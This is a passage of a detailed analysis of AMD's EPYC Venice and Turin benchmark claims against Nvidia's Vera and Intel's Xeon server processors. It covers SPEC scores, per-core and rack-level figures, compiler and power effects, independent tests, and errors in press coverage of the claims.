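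The compiler also matters a good deal. SPEC lists a score of 1,070 for a Dell server with two 9755s and a vendor's compiler, 19 percent more than Nvidia measured with GCC. The servers and settings also differ, so the compiler may not account for the whole gap. Nvidia says it chose GCC because it better represents how people compile agent software, which is a fair argument.

Nvidia's compiler options may have held back the EPYC. Nvidia says it used the same GCC options on both systems, with `-mcpu` set to match each chip. On Arm, this option lets the compiler use all of a chip's instructions, but in GCC for x86 it is an outdated name for an option that only tunes code for a chip, without enabling its newer instructions. If Nvidia did use `-mcpu` on the EPYC, the chip ran more generic code than it needed to, but the paper may be describing the options loosely.

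Nvidia's other comparisons are also with Turin. It claims Vera is 2.6 times as fast on PageRank, an algorithm that follows links through a large graph, and 1.2 times as fast on the ClickHouse database. It also measured 12.7 GB/s of memory bandwidth per core for Vera and 3.1 GB/s for Turin. Multiplying by the core counts gives Vera 2.8 times the total bandwidth, a little less than the "more than 3x" in the paper. Venice has a higher peak bandwidth than Vera when fitted with MRDIMMs, so this advantage doesn't carry over to it.

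### AMD's July comparison

AMD based its own runs on Nvidia's configuration, also using GCC 15.2 and two processors per server, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD exec was 'very happy' to see Nvidia's Vera performance results*. AMD then claimed 2.2 times Vera's throughput for the 256-core EPYC 9996 and 1.2 times Vera's per-core performance for a 96-core high-frequency model. The ratios below are calculated from the published scores.

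| Two-processor server | Score | Relative to Vera | Score per core | Per core, relative to Vera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera, 88 cores | 925 | 1.00 | 5.26 | 1.00 |
| Venice, 96 cores | 1,210 | 1.31 | 6.30 | 1.20 |
| Venice, 256 cores | 2,070 | 2.24 | 4.04 | 0.77 |

When both chips are fully loaded, a core in the 256-core Venice does about 77 percent of the work of a Vera core, a figure AMD's slide leaves out. AMD's June SPECrate results had implied that the Venice core was 16 percent ahead. Venice still has higher total throughput because it has 2.91 times as many cores.

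Tom's Hardware puts the 96-core chip's per-core lead at 18.8 percent instead of 20 percent, apparently because it divided the rounded scores, 6.3 by 5.3. The unrounded scores give 19.9 percent, so AMD's figure of 1.2x is correct.

Ravi Kuppuswany, a corporate vice president at AMD, said the company was "very happy that Nvidia published their Vera performance." He said AMD had expected a per-core lead of at least 10 percent and found 20 percent before it had finished tuning. Nvidia's score could also improve because it tested Vera on pre-production hardware.

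As Tom's Hardware describes Nvidia's position, the company isn't trying to beat a 256-core chip on throughput, because it designed Vera as a single chip for a single purpose. Nvidia vice president Ian Buck had already told the site that Vera's design would "come at the cost of the legacy workload". AMD could counter that Nvidia sells only one Vera model, so there is no denser one to compare with. Both points are reasonable. The throughput result helps buyers who want the most work from each server, but it is weak evidence of which company designed the better core.

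It is also unclear which 96-core chip AMD tested. AMD lists its power as 600 watts, but the 96-core model in the launch line-up, the EPYC 9686F, is rated at 500. StorageReview mentions another version of this chip, the EPYC 9G76, which AMD uses in its Helios AI racks. That might be the 600-watt part, though neither outlet says so.

The 1.2 figure depends on the chip's power limit. At 600 watts, the 96-core chip has 33 percent more rated power than a 450-watt Vera and does 31 percent more work, so the two are about equal per watt. If a 500-watt chip could reach the same score, it would do 18 percent more work per watt than Vera. AMD has not published such a result for the 9686F, and a lower power limit would normally reduce the score.

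### The per-core claims from June to July

AMD's June document projected per-core leads over Vera of 27 percent for a 64-core Venice chip and 11 percent for a 96-core one. AMD first estimated each server's SPECrate 2017 score relative to Vera's and then divided by the relative number of cores:

- 64 cores: 0.92 / (64/88) = 0.92 / 0.727 = 1.27
- 96 cores: 1.21 / (96/88) = 1.21 / 1.091 = 1.11

By AMD's own estimate, the server with the larger per-core lead does 8 percent less total work than Vera. It leads per core only because it has 27 percent fewer cores.

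The June and July figures come from different benchmark suites, so the rise from 1.11 to 1.20 does not necessarily mean the chip improved. The June figure is a projection on the 2017 suite, with Vera's score estimated from Grace, while the July figure comes from runs of the 2026 suite. The power ratings may also differ, since AMD gave none for the 96-core chip in June.

Having fewer cores raises a chip's per-core score because the cores share its power, memory bandwidth and cache. At 600 watts, each core in the 96-core chip gets 6.25 watts, compared with 2.3 in the 256-core chip and 5.1 for a Vera core at its top setting. The extra power allows higher clock speeds. SPEC lists base clocks of 2.55 GHz for the 256-core EPYC 9996, 3.4 GHz for the 96-core 9686F and 3.75 GHz for the 64-core 9586F. The 96-core chip also uses the standard Zen 6 core instead of the compact Zen 6c. Each of its cores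 has up to 17 GB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 6.4 GB/s in the 256-core chip.

The effect is easy to see in published SPECrate 2026 results for Turin, all from server makers or AMD using vendors' compilers.

| Turin model | Cores per processor | Processors | Score | Score per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9375F | 32 | 1 | 200 | 6.25 |
| EPYC 9575F | 64 | 2 | 630 | 4.92 |
| EPYC 9755 | 128 | 2 | 1,070 | 4.18 |
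| EPYC 9965 | 192 | 2 | 1,270 | 3.31 |

The 32-core chip scores almost twice as much per core as the 192-core chip, although both are from the same generation. Its score is also 19 percent higher than Vera's 5.26, a lead nearly as large as the one AMD advertises for Venice. Most or all of the 32-core chip's lead probably comes from the compiler. Adjusting its score for the 19 percent gap between Dell's and Nvidia's results for the 9755 lowers it to 5.25, about the same as Vera's.

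AMD could therefore have claimed a larger lead by testing a Venice chip with fewer cores. Comparing 96 cores with Vera's 88 is fairer than the 64-core comparison in AMD's June document, and a harder test for AMD. The main weakness of the 96-core comparison is the difference in power between the two chips.

The other per-core lead in the launch material, 1.7 times, relied on AMD's own compiler and a different edition of SPEC. If that compiler raised Venice's score by 19 percent, the July lead of 1.20 would become 1.43. The remaining gap to 1.7 would have to come from the change of edition or from AMD's estimate for Vera. The 1.20 figure is more reliable because both companies used the same compiler version and Nvidia itself measured Vera's score.

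AMD's marketing applies the claim more widely. In *The Agentic Era Runs on a CPU Foundation*, AMD promises "Leadership Per-Core Performance" for its new processors. It uses the same phrase elsewhere for the whole SP7 family, which it recommends for running agent sandboxes. That family includes the 256-core EPYC 9996, whose cores are slower than Vera's, at least on this benchmark.

### The September white paper

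AMD's September white paper puts the EPYC 9996's throughput at 2.24 times that of Vera and 2.37 times that of Intel's Xeon 6980P, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD shares first official benchmarks for EPYC 'Venice' CPUs, targets Nvidia*, published on September 18. The paper gives the lead to one more decimal place but reuses the July runs, so it does not provide a second, independent measurement. AMD also repeated its claim of a per-core lead of about 20 percent for the 96-core chip.

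Tom's Hardware warns that AMD's comparisons with Vera mix data from different sources, some of which use different major releases of GCC. If one company tests with GCC 15 and another with GCC 16, the ratio between their results reflects the compilers as well as the processors. Phoronix used GCC 16.1 for its tests of Vera in May, so a fair comparison with those results would need the same release on Venice.

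The warning applies less to the 2.24 figure, because both companies used GCC 15.2. But Nvidia ran one half of the comparison and AMD the other. AMD also doesn't specify whether it ran the usual one copy of the benchmark per thread, which would be 1,024 copies for two EPYC 9996s.

Some headlines gave a higher figure, "up to 3.4 times", which most likely comes from AMD's July tests against Intel, not from any test of Vera. Venice's largest lead over Intel's Xeon 6980P in the five main tests was 3.42 times, on TPCx-AI, which would explain the "up to".

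A similar number exists for Vera, so the two are easy to confuse. *World's Best Server CPU Portfolio for the Agentic AI Era*, AMD's July infographic, contains AMD's SPECrate 2017 estimates, which put two EPYC 9996s at 3.36 times the score of two Veras. In the same month, AMD also cited a 2.24-times lead over Vera from runs of the newer suite.

### The rack lead recalculated

The new scores can replace the SPECrate row in AMD's June rack model. Neither company has published this calculation, but the June model and the July runs both use two-processor servers. Dividing Venice's lead of 2.24 times by its relative node power of 1.41 gives a rack-level lead of about 1.6 times, compared with 2.40 in the June table.

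The same method works for the other two chips. The Xeon's ratio to Vera comes from AMD's September figures (2.24/2.37), and Turin's is based on Dell's published score of 1,270.

| | One node relative to Vera, June | One node relative to Vera, SPEC CPU 2026 | Rack relative to Vera, June | Rack relative to Vera, SPEC CPU 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 6980P | 1.73 | 0.94 | 1.47 | 0.80 |
| EPYC 9965 (Turin) | 1.89 | 1.37 | 1.60 | 1.16 |
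| EPYC 9996 (Venice) | 3.38 | 2.24 | 2.40 | 1.59 |

Vera does much better against all three chips than AMD assumed in June. The Xeon rack falls from well ahead of the Vera rack to 20 percent behind it. The Turin rack keeps a small lead, but Turin's score was obtained with a vendor's compiler, while Vera's was obtained with GCC. If both had used GCC, the two racks would probably be about level.

The compiler change explains part of Venice's drop. AMD's estimate of 4,900 on the 2017 suite assumes its own compiler, while the score of 2,070 on the 2026 suite used GCC. Adding 19 percent to Venice's new score would raise its rack lead from 1.6 times to about 1.9 times, still well below 2.40.

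The remaining difference must come from the suites, AMD's estimates for the 2017 suite, or both. If both suites gave the same ratio between the chips' scores and AMD's 4,900 is right, Vera would score about 1,840 on the 2017 suite, not the 1,459 AMD estimated. That is 2.5 times Nvidia's score for Grace, more than the doubling Nvidia claims for Vera, so AMD underestimating Vera is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The newer suite has about twice as much source code and uses up to 64 GB of memory, which may favour Vera because it has large instruction caches and plenty of memory bandwidth per core.

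The 1.6 also depends on AMD's figure for node power, which assumes that Vera runs at 450 watts. Nvidia doesn't state the power setting at which Vera scored 925. If Vera reached that score at a lower setting, more Vera nodes would fit in the rack and Venice's lead would shrink further.

Replacing 2.40 with 1.59 lowers the average of AMD's six workloads from 3.30 to 3.08. If the other five results fell by the same proportion, the average would be about 2.2. It isn't possible to tell from the SPEC scores whether they would, because none of the 14 programs is a web server or a cache, and the only database, SQLite, runs inside an application instead of serving many clients over a network.

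## Outside tests of Vera and Venice

Until the autumn of 2026, the figures for Venice came from AMD, and the figures for Vera came from Nvidia or from the tests Nvidia had restricted in May. In October and November, three groups outside the two companies published their own measurements.

Phoronix tested Vera again in early October, running a set of scientific programs on a server with two of the processors. ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026) and TweakPC's *NVIDIA* report the results. Tom's Hardware published *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center* on October 30 and its test of Venice on November 10, the day AMD declared the chip generally available. *NVIDIA Vera* (Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith, 2026), from the University of Bristol, compares one Vera with single chips from AMD and Intel and with Vera's predecessor,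 Grace.

| Tester | Chips under test | Compared with | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoronix, October | two Veras | two EPYC 9575Fs, two EPYC 9755s, two Xeon 6980Ps | scientific computing |
| Tom's Hardware, October 30 | standalone Vera | Turin and Intel's Granite Rapids-AP | SPEC CPU, Python, AI, memory, compression, Java, databases, encryption, scientific computing, compilation, video encoding, rendering |
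| Tom's Hardware, November 10 | two EPYC 9996s; the 96-core EPYC 9686F | Turin and Vera | SPEC CPU, Python, memory, compression, rendering, Java, databases, scientific computing, compilation |
| Bristol, November | one Vera | one Grace, one 96-core Turin, one 96-core Granite Rapids | memory and latency tests, small kernels, six scientific applications |

Granite Rapids is Intel's name for the generation that includes the Xeon 6980P.

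Phoronix gave every server 1,536 GB of memory, using LPDDR5X-9600 for Vera, DDR5-6400 for the EPYC chips and MRDIMM-8800 for the Xeons. The Bristol team tested an air-cooled engineering sample of Vera, capped at the equivalent of 450 watts, and used the GCC 15.3 compiler on every chip. Nvidia lent the team the sample and invited them to its headquarters. The team rented the AMD and Intel machines from Amazon's cloud. *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* (Roach, 2026) reports that Tom's Hardware ran its Vera tests on a local server and that anyone can now rent standalone Veras from Oracle.

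### Venice against the previous generation

Tom's Hardware measured gains of up to 93 percent (1.93x) for two EPYC 9996s over the previous generation, so AMD's "up to 1.7x" did not overstate the maximum gain. The best result AMD published in July was 1.86x, for a language model on two-processor servers.

The significance of the 93 percent gain depends on which Turin chip was the baseline. Venice has a third more cores than the 192-core model, so each core would be doing 45 percent more work. It has twice as many cores as the 128-core model, in which case each would be doing slightly less. A per-core gain of 45 percent would be far above the 13 percent average in AMD's five main July tests. Higher memory bandwidth could explain it, since bandwidth rises by two thirds with ordinary modules and by more with MRDIMMs.

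A maximum also gives little idea of the typical gain. The gains in AMD's five main tests of July 11 ranged from 1.18 to 1.73 times and averaged 1.50. The tests at Tom's Hardware strain quite different parts of a chip. Rendering, compression and compilation can usually keep every core busy, which suits a processor with 256 of them. An ordinary Python program runs mostly on one thread, so extra cores help only if the tester starts many copies. Memory test results stop improving once the memory channels are full, and a database can stall when many threads try to use the same record.

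Neither review has a section on web serving, where AMD's own results differed most. AMD reported gains over Turin of 18 and 54 percent, nine days apart.

The best available figure for single-thread speed on the 256-core chip comes from an October leak. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked 256-core Zen 6c EPYC CPU destroys Zen 5* reports a 24 percent gain in work per clock cycle. Leaked results deserve caution, but this one is compatible with AMD's smaller gain per core under full load, when 256 cores share the chip's power and memory bandwidth.

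### Venice against Vera

Tom's Hardware found the 96-core EPYC 9686F ahead of Vera. This supports AMD's claim of a per-core lead, but not necessarily the 20 percent it claims, because a smaller per-core lead would also put the 9686F ahead.

In July AMD listed its 96-core chip at 600 watts, but the 9686F is rated at 500. Tom's Hardware tested the model that customers can buy, so its result suggests that AMD's advantage over Vera does not depend entirely on a special high-power version.

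For the 256-core chip, AMD claims 2.24 times Vera's throughput, based on a SPECrate 2026 score of 2,070 with GCC. A comparison with Turin gives a rough check:

- Two 192-core Turin chips have a published score of 1,270 with a vendor's compiler, so Venice would be 1.63 times as fast.
- If GCC lowers that score as much as it seemed to lower the 128-core chip's, Turin would score about 1,070 and Venice would be 1.94 times as fast.

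The 93 percent gain at Tom's Hardware is almost exactly at the top of this range. AMD's score is therefore believable, but reaching it with GCC may require Venice to average as large a gain across 14 programs as it showed in the best outside result. AMD might also have chosen better compiler options for Venice than Nvidia chose for Turin, in which case the score of 2,070 could still be right even though the real gain over Turin is smaller.

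Official results from server makers would be better evidence, but on July 22 AMD still cited Turin's 3,240 as the highest published integer score on the 2017 suite. Tom's Hardware labels its November scores for both Venice chips as estimates.

The choice of benchmark suite can change which chip leads, as results for older chips show. On the floating-point half of SPEC CPU 2026, which consists largely of scientific and engineering programs, SPEC lists 910 for a Dell server with two Intel Xeon 6980Ps and 860 for one with two AMD EPYC 9755s, a 6 percent lead for Intel. In AMD's July replay of agent sessions, the same EPYC model beat the same Xeon by 30 percent.

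AMD's 2.24 figure comes from the integer half of SPEC CPU 2026. Vera would probably do better on the floating-point half. The suite includes CloverLeaf and TeaLeaf, two small programs also used in the Bristol study. Both simulate physical processes on a grid and depend on memory bandwidth, and Vera was the fastest chip in the study at running them.

### Where Vera leads and where it trails

In Phoronix's October tests, two Veras had the highest overall average, ahead of two 128-core EPYC 9755s and two 128-core Xeons. ServerNews reports that Vera usually peaked at 3.2 to 3.3 GHz, compared with 4.3 GHz for the 9755 and 5.0 GHz for the 64-core 9575F. Vera won with fewer cores than two of its three rivals and a lower clock speed than any of them, so each core must do much more work per cycle in these programs. ServerNews lists no 192-core Turin among the rivals, though TweakPC calls them the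 fastest current x86 platforms. Venice was not yet generally available.

The tests favoured Vera's main strength, memory bandwidth, which the Bristol team measured with STREAM, a benchmark that reads and writes arrays too large for the cache. Vera reached 1,088 GB/s, or 89 percent of its theoretical peak. The Intel chip reached 553 GB/s, Grace 449 and the 96-core Turin chip 332. Vera's result works out to 12.4 GB/s per core, close to the 12.7 that Nvidia had published.

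Tom's Hardware also found that Vera had the highest memory bandwidth of the chips in its October test. Vera came first in Python too, which matters more for AMD's argument because so much agent software uses Python.

Moore and colleagues found Vera fastest in most of the programs they tested, but slower by a large margin in the others. The ratios below are calculated from their results and use Vera's faster result where they report both one and two threads per core. A ratio below 1 means Vera was slower.

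| Test | Vera relative to 96-core Turin | Vera relative to 96-core Granite Rapids |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM memory bandwidth | 3.28 | 1.97 |
| CP2K, forces between atoms | 1.63 | 1.31 |
| CASTEP, properties of materials | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| GROMACS, molecular dynamics | – | 0.61 |
| miniBUDE, drug docking | 0.42 | – |
| CG, sparse equations, large problem | 0.82 | – |
| Average of six applications | – | 1.10 |

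Vera loses mostly when a program does a lot of arithmetic on little data. Its cores process 128 bits at a time, while the AMD and Intel chips can process 512. On miniBUDE, each Vera core had to issue 3.9 times as many instructions as a Turin core. It completed them at a faster rate but still finished far behind. Vera beat Turin on a smaller version of CG but lost on the large one, where it spent much of its time looking up the location of data in memory.

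Some of Vera's wins also deserve less weight. On one arithmetic kernel, the AMD chip was busy only 61 percent of the time and the Intel chip 53 percent, and the researchers could not find out why. Amazon's version of the Turin chip runs only one thread per core, so it could not use the second thread that helped Vera in several tests. However, the team used general-purpose math libraries that nobody had yet tuned for Vera. Shilov reports Nvidia's claim that such tuning can raise performance by up to 39 percent.

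These results do not carry over directly to Venice, because Vera's biggest advantage over Turin is memory bandwidth, which is also where AMD changed its chip most. With MRDIMMs, the 96-core Venice has a theoretical 17 GB/s per core, more than the 14.0 GB/s that follows from Vera's unrounded peak of 1,229 GB/s. The bandwidth programs can use may be lower. Nvidia's measurement of the 128-core Turin works out to about 65 percent of that chip's theoretical peak. If Venice also reached only 65 percent, programs would get about 1,060 of its theoretical 1,638 GB/s, slightly less than Bristol measured on Vera.

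Venice may also lose less time than Turin to data exchange between dies. In the Bristol tests, two Turin cores on the same eight-core die exchanged data in about 27 nanoseconds, but cores on different dies needed 130 to 244. Vera has all its cores on one die, and its slowest pair took 77. The 256-core Venice puts 32 cores on each die, so more of the exchanges can stay within a die. This hardly matters for the many separate copies of a program in AMD's rack model, since they rarely exchange data.

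### A second check on AMD's estimate of Vera

For its 3.3x claim, AMD assumed that Vera is 1.63 times as fast as Grace. In the Bristol study, Moore and colleagues compared one Vera processor with one Grace processor and found a higher average gain in all three of their groups of programs. The last two columns use each average in place of 1.63 in AMD's rack formula.

| Programs | Vera relative to Grace | Turin rack relative to Vera rack | Venice rack relative to Vera rack |
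|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's assumption | 1.63 | 2.37 | 3.30 |
| Six scientific applications | 1.89 | 2.04 | 2.85 |
| Nine NAS kernels | 2.13 | 1.81 | 2.53 |
| Four small proxy programs | 2.41 | 1.60 | 2.23 |

The NAS kernels are short programs based on fluid dynamics, and the proxy programs imitate the core of larger scientific codes. None of them is a web server, cache or database, so the lower rows can't be used to correct AMD's claim, but they show how widely the multiplier varies with the type of program. Even among the six applications, Vera's gain ranged from 1.43 on CASTEP to at least 2.20 on the fluid simulator OpenFOAM, whose speed rose almost in proportion to memory bandwidth.

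Two of the measurements give opposite hints about AMD's server programs. Neutral, a particle simulation, spends much of its time waiting for data from scattered places in memory. Running a second thread per core made it 1.91 times as fast on Vera. Databases and key-value stores often wait for memory similarly, and Grace runs only one thread per core, so Vera's gain over Grace in those programs could well exceed 1.63.

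But when the data was much larger than the caches, Vera took longer than any of the other chips to fetch a single item from main memory. Large Redis and Memcached servers do such fetches constantly. Vera can predict some irregular access patterns and fetch the data early, but only if the patterns repeat, and requests from thousands of users may not. AMD's assumption could therefore be about right for these servers, even though it is too low for scientific software.

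The second thread added much less elsewhere. Across the scientific applications, it raised Vera's speed by 11 percent on average, and only four of the nine NAS kernels gained at all. One kernel ran 39 percent slower at its default settings because the two threads competed for the same cache. AMD counts every thread as room for another agent, but these results show that a second thread can add almost no capacity or even reduce it.

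### Measured power

AMD's rack model uses rated power because AMD had no measurements of Vera. Phoronix has since tested the chip, and in its October tests two Veras drew 842 watts on average and peaked at 1,044, according to ServerNews. Two EPYC 9755s drew about the same, two EPYC 9575Fs drew slightly more, and the two Xeons drew close to a kilowatt.

That is 94 percent of the rated power for Vera, about 84 percent for the 9755 and nearly 100 percent for the Xeon. Going by the ratings, a pair of 500-watt Turin chips would use 11 percent more power than a pair of Veras, but in these tests the two pairs used about the same amount. The Vera pair's peak power was above its combined rating of 900 watts. The chips may exceed the rating for short periods, or the sensor may include power used by something besides the processors, such as memory.

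Because Vera also had the highest average performance, it did more work per watt than the 128-core Turin chip in scientific programs. The same readings improve Turin's result in AMD's rack model, which assumed that 0.85 Turin nodes fit in the space of one Vera node. If the 192-core Turin chip draws as much power as the 128-core chip, which has the same power rating, that figure rises to about 0.94, and Turin's average lead over Vera rises from 2.37 times to about 2.6 times.

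Venice's 3.3x lead could grow or shrink if it is calculated from actual power use instead of rated power. Chiappetta (2026), in *AMD EPYC 9006 Venice Unveiled*, lists the rise to 600 watts as a drawback of the new line, but a rating does not show how much power the chip uses under load. If Venice draws its full 600 watts while Vera averages 421, the lead falls to about 3.1x. If Venice stays at 84 percent of its rating, as the EPYC 9755 did, the lead rises to about 3.7x. Both estimates use AMD's performance figures and assume that the power used by the rest of each server scales with that of its processors.

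AMD's model also doesn't include scientific programs. A web server or database may leave parts of the chip idle and draw less power. Phoronix's power readings exclude most of the server, including its fans and network cards.

No outside tester appears to have measured a full rack of Vera or Venice at a fixed power. A tester could check much of AMD's claim with one server of each, by running AMD's six workloads on both and measuring power at the wall. Those measurements would replace both estimates in AMD's formula.

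## How the press reported the claims

AMD's June post mixed cautious and confident wording. AMD calls the rack "modeled", Turin's lead "estimated" and Venice's "projected" when it introduces the 3.3x figure. But AMD also claims "clear rack-scale leadership", and the post's title ends with "AMD EPYC Delivers It Today". The press reports, most of which came out on June 10 and 11, similarly range from cautious to confident.

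### Headlines and caveats

Three outlets used combative verbs. Mujtaba's *AMD Says EPYC Turin Already Crushes NVIDIA Vera by 2.37x* covered the post for the hardware site Wccftech, HotHardware wrote "smokes", and PCMag wrote "trounce". The opening paragraphs of PCMag's report also appear in APH Networks' *AMD: Our Next Server Chips Will Trounce Nvidia's Vera*. TweakTown's *AMD says its next-gen EPYC 'Venice' processor is over 3X faster* attributes the claim to AMD. Schilling's *AMD: Venice ist schneller als NVIDIAs Vera-CPU*, written for the German site Hardwareluxx, has the shortest version, that Venice is faster than Nvidia's Vera CPU.

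Other headlines were plainer, including DataCenterNews' *AMD touts EPYC rack throughput for agentic AI systems* (2026), TechSpot's *AMD claims next-gen Zen 6 server CPU will deliver 330%* and ShiftDelete.Net's *AMD Zen 6 Processors Challenge Nvidia with 256-Core Power*.

| Report | Headline wording | Headline or first paragraph says the figure is modelled or estimated | Says AMD had not tested Vera | Names the 1.63 multiplier |
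|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | "first estimated EPYC Venice benchmarks" | yes | yes | yes |
| ShiftDelete.Net | "Challenge Nvidia with 256-Core Power" | yes | yes | no |
| PCMag, via APH Networks | "Will Trounce Nvidia's Vera" | yes | yes | not in the opening |
| DataCenterNews | "touts EPYC rack throughput" | yes | no | no |
| TechSpot | "330% of Nvidia Vera's performance per rack" | yes | no | no |
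| Overclock3D | "huge CPU advantage" | no, second paragraph | yes | yes |
| HotHardware | "Smokes NVIDIA Vera" | no, second paragraph | indirectly | no |
| TweakTown | "over 3X faster than NVIDIA Vera" | no, further down | indirectly | no |
| Wccftech (Mujtaba) | "Crushes NVIDIA Vera by 2.37x" | no, further down | no | no |

Some articles with loud headlines still reported the claims carefully. PCMag called the comparison an estimate in its first paragraph and soon added that AMD had no Vera chips. HotHardware explained the modelling in its second paragraph and pointed out AMD's incentive to make a competitor look bad.

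Tom's Hardware reported the claims most carefully. It described the limits of the comparison before the results because, it wrote, those limits "completely change the framing". However, its first sentence called the figures AMD's "first official benchmarks" for Venice.

The Wccftech report is the most misleading of the nine. Mujtaba writes "modeled" once and "estimates" later, but he also describes what AMD used "for testing" and introduces the figures as "test results". A reader could easily conclude that AMD had run Venice and Vera side by side. His headline also places the result "in Agentic AI", although AMD states in its post that the six workloads do not model complete agent pipelines.

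Only Tom's Hardware and Overclock3D give the 1.63 multiplier for Vera. PCMag and ShiftDelete.Net mention the 1.7 factor that AMD applied to its own older chip to project Venice's performance, but give no number for Vera. Their readers are therefore likely to direct their doubts at the Venice projection, even though it is the safer half of the calculation.

Some reports also drew on others, so fewer people had studied AMD's method than the number of reports suggests. PCMag credits Tom's Hardware, and tbreak's *AMD Venice vs Nvidia Vera*, written for data-centre buyers in the Gulf, credits PCMag. IT Brief UK ran the DataCenterNews story a day later as *AMD touts EPYC rack throughput for agentic AI systems* (Tarre, 2026). ShiftDelete.Net attributes an objection about heat and interconnects to unnamed industry analysts, but Tom's Hardware had already raised it.

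The Tom's Hardware article did not mention that Phoronix had tested only one Vera, which left its performance in two-processor servers unknown. A reader, bit_user, pointed this out in the comments.

### Restatements that changed the claim

TweakTown's headline presents a rack-level figure, 3.3x, as the speed of a processor. The figure depends on how many servers fit the power budget, so it doesn't measure the speed of a single chip or core.

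TweakTown made two more mistakes in the same article. In its summary, it credited the 256-core Venice with 27 percent better performance per core, but AMD claimed that lead only for the 64-core version. It also wrote that the 3.3x figure accounts for Venice's 36,000 cores per rack against Vera's 22,500, but those counts come from AMD's separate density comparison, not from the 100 kW model.

HotHardware wrote that Venice would increase AMD's lead to 330 percent, but a rack that does 3.3 times as much work is ahead by 230 percent. TechSpot correctly wrote "330% of".

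HotHardware also gave the rack results as performance per watt. The ratio is the same, but readers will probably take the phrase to mean that someone measured the power.

Mujtaba described AMD's per-core leads of 27 and 11 percent as "single-threaded performance". Those figures measure per-core performance on a fully loaded server, and the ranking could differ when only one core is working. AMD may have encouraged the mistake by putting the figures under the heading "Threaded Performance" in its post.

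Overclock3D calculated from AMD's table that Venice "outperformed" Turin by 39 percent in a rack and took this as a sign of much better power efficiency. The arithmetic is right (3.30/2.37), but the gain follows from AMD's assumption that each Venice node delivers about 1.7 times Turin's performance for 1.2 times the power. Overclock3D also misprinted the power budget as 10 kW in that sentence, which doesn't affect the result.

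Two reports misdescribed AMD's method. TechSpot wrote that AMD used Phoronix's figures for its Venice projections, but AMD used them to estimate Vera's performance. ShiftDelete.Net wrote that AMD applied performance multipliers to the processors' TDPs, which AMD's model uses only to calculate how many nodes fit in the rack. ShiftDelete.Net also called the data behind the Vera estimate "Phoronix-verified", but Phoronix supplied only the gain over Grace and did not check AMD's Grace results.

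### An answer to Nvidia

Most reports presented the post as AMD's reply to Phoronix's May review, for which Nvidia had restricted the choice of tests. Tom's Hardware called AMD's figures mostly a way to "fire back". TechSpot's subheading contrasted an "Nvidia-controlled benchmark" with AMD's "internal performance calculations". HotHardware wrote that Nvidia had obviously crafted the comparisons to suit Vera and that AMD's numbers were "specifically curated as well".

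NVIDIA had already quoted the review in its marketing, using Larabel's description of Vera as "the most formidable competition" that Intel's and AMD's x86 chips had faced. Mujtaba had reported the same tests under a headline that Vera outperforms EPYC and Xeon. In June he called them "closed-door benchmarks" and noted the missing power data.

AMD's estimate of Vera's performance depends on those closed-door tests. Overclock3D points this out, but Mujtaba doesn't. If Nvidia chose programs on which Vera gained unusually much over Grace, then the 1.63 figure is too high and AMD's model understates Venice's lead. Later evidence mostly suggests the opposite, but either way, a reader who dismisses the Phoronix results can't rely on the 3.3x figure.

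The post does not mention Phoronix, which appears only in the methodology document. In its sharpest passage, AMD argues that servers already on sale exceed a rack density that others had "positioned as future-looking", and compares cores with "sandboxes", the unit Nvidia uses for its Vera rack. Futurum Group therefore treats the post as a reply to what Intel and Nvidia had announced in Taipei a week earlier. That explanation fits the text better, although AMD may well have had both in mind.

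### Futurum's analysis

Brendan Burke, a research director at Futurum Group, wrote the most detailed commentary on the business side of the claim. He argues that AMD followed its rivals in using the rack as the unit of comparison because that measure suits its high core counts.

Burke mainly criticizes AMD for comparing its chips with Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P instead of the 288-core Xeon 6+. AMD's lead of about 1.6 times over the 6980P is therefore a poor guide to how Turin would compare with Intel's densest chip. Burke adds that AMD's criticism of "proprietary promises" applies to Nvidia but not to Intel, which has its own dense x86 rack. He is inconsistent about that rack's status in June, writing both that it "is planned to reach" its core count and that it "already reaches" it.

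Burke sees AMD's lasting advantage in standard racks and in the x86 software that customers already run. This matters because Arm-based chips are gaining market share. Futurum puts their share of data-centre CPUs at 25.0 percent in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 45.3 percent for Intel.

He said that to win on density outright, AMD had to ship Venice in the second half of 2026 and compare it directly with Intel's 288-core chip. AMD announced general availability in November, but it has only partly made that comparison. AMD's July infographic includes the 288-core chip when comparing threads per watt, while its SPECrate comparison and its claim to the most agents per rack still use the 128-core Xeon.

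Futurum discloses that it does or has done research, analysis and advisory work for many technology companies, "including those mentioned in this article". The article discusses AMD, Intel and Nvidia, so these ties could bias it toward any of them, and Futurum doesn't say who its current clients are. Burke says he owns no shares in any of the companies. Futurum also discloses that it generated the article with the support of AI.

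Burke calls the 3.3x figure a modelled estimate but does not mention that AMD derived Vera's performance from Grace.

### The coverage in July and September

By late July reporters had better numbers, including AMD's claim, based on SPEC runs, of 2.2 times Vera's throughput per server. *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core* (Mujtaba, 2026) used a verb as strong as the one in June. Its "single-core" lead is again based on a fully loaded server's score divided by its number of cores, and Digital Citizen made the same mistake.

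In its launch report, Tom's Hardware contrasted the new "concrete benchmarks" with the "extrapolated performance" of June, but did not compare the numbers. Its follow-up article on AMD's 2.2x figure did not mention the 3.3x figure from June either. The two are not directly comparable because 2.2x is per server and 3.3x is per rack. The comparable June figure is 3.4x, AMD's implied lead per server on general computing.

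The June and July charts both labeled their results "estimated". In June the word meant a calculation, while in July, as Tom's Hardware explained, it meant real runs that AMD had not submitted to SPEC. Readers could not tell from the label that the July results were much better evidence.

In *Helping Normalize NVIDIA Vera to AMD EPYC*, published in ServeTheHome's newsletter, Kennedy (2026) wrote that Nvidia "took some fairly significant liberties" to get its headline figures for Vera.

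The 3.3x figure reappeared in Digital Citizen's launch report as "up to 3.3 times more performance per watt in general-purpose servers". The article lists it a few lines below the 2.2x throughput figure and attributes all the comparisons to "AMD's own testing". The two figures cannot come from the same test. If a Venice server does 2.2 times the work of a Vera server and its processors have 1.33 times the rated power, it does about 1.7 times the work per watt. AMD's estimates on the older SPEC suite would give 2.5 times. The 3.3x figure almost certainly comes from the June model, so within six weeks a calculation was being reported as a test result.

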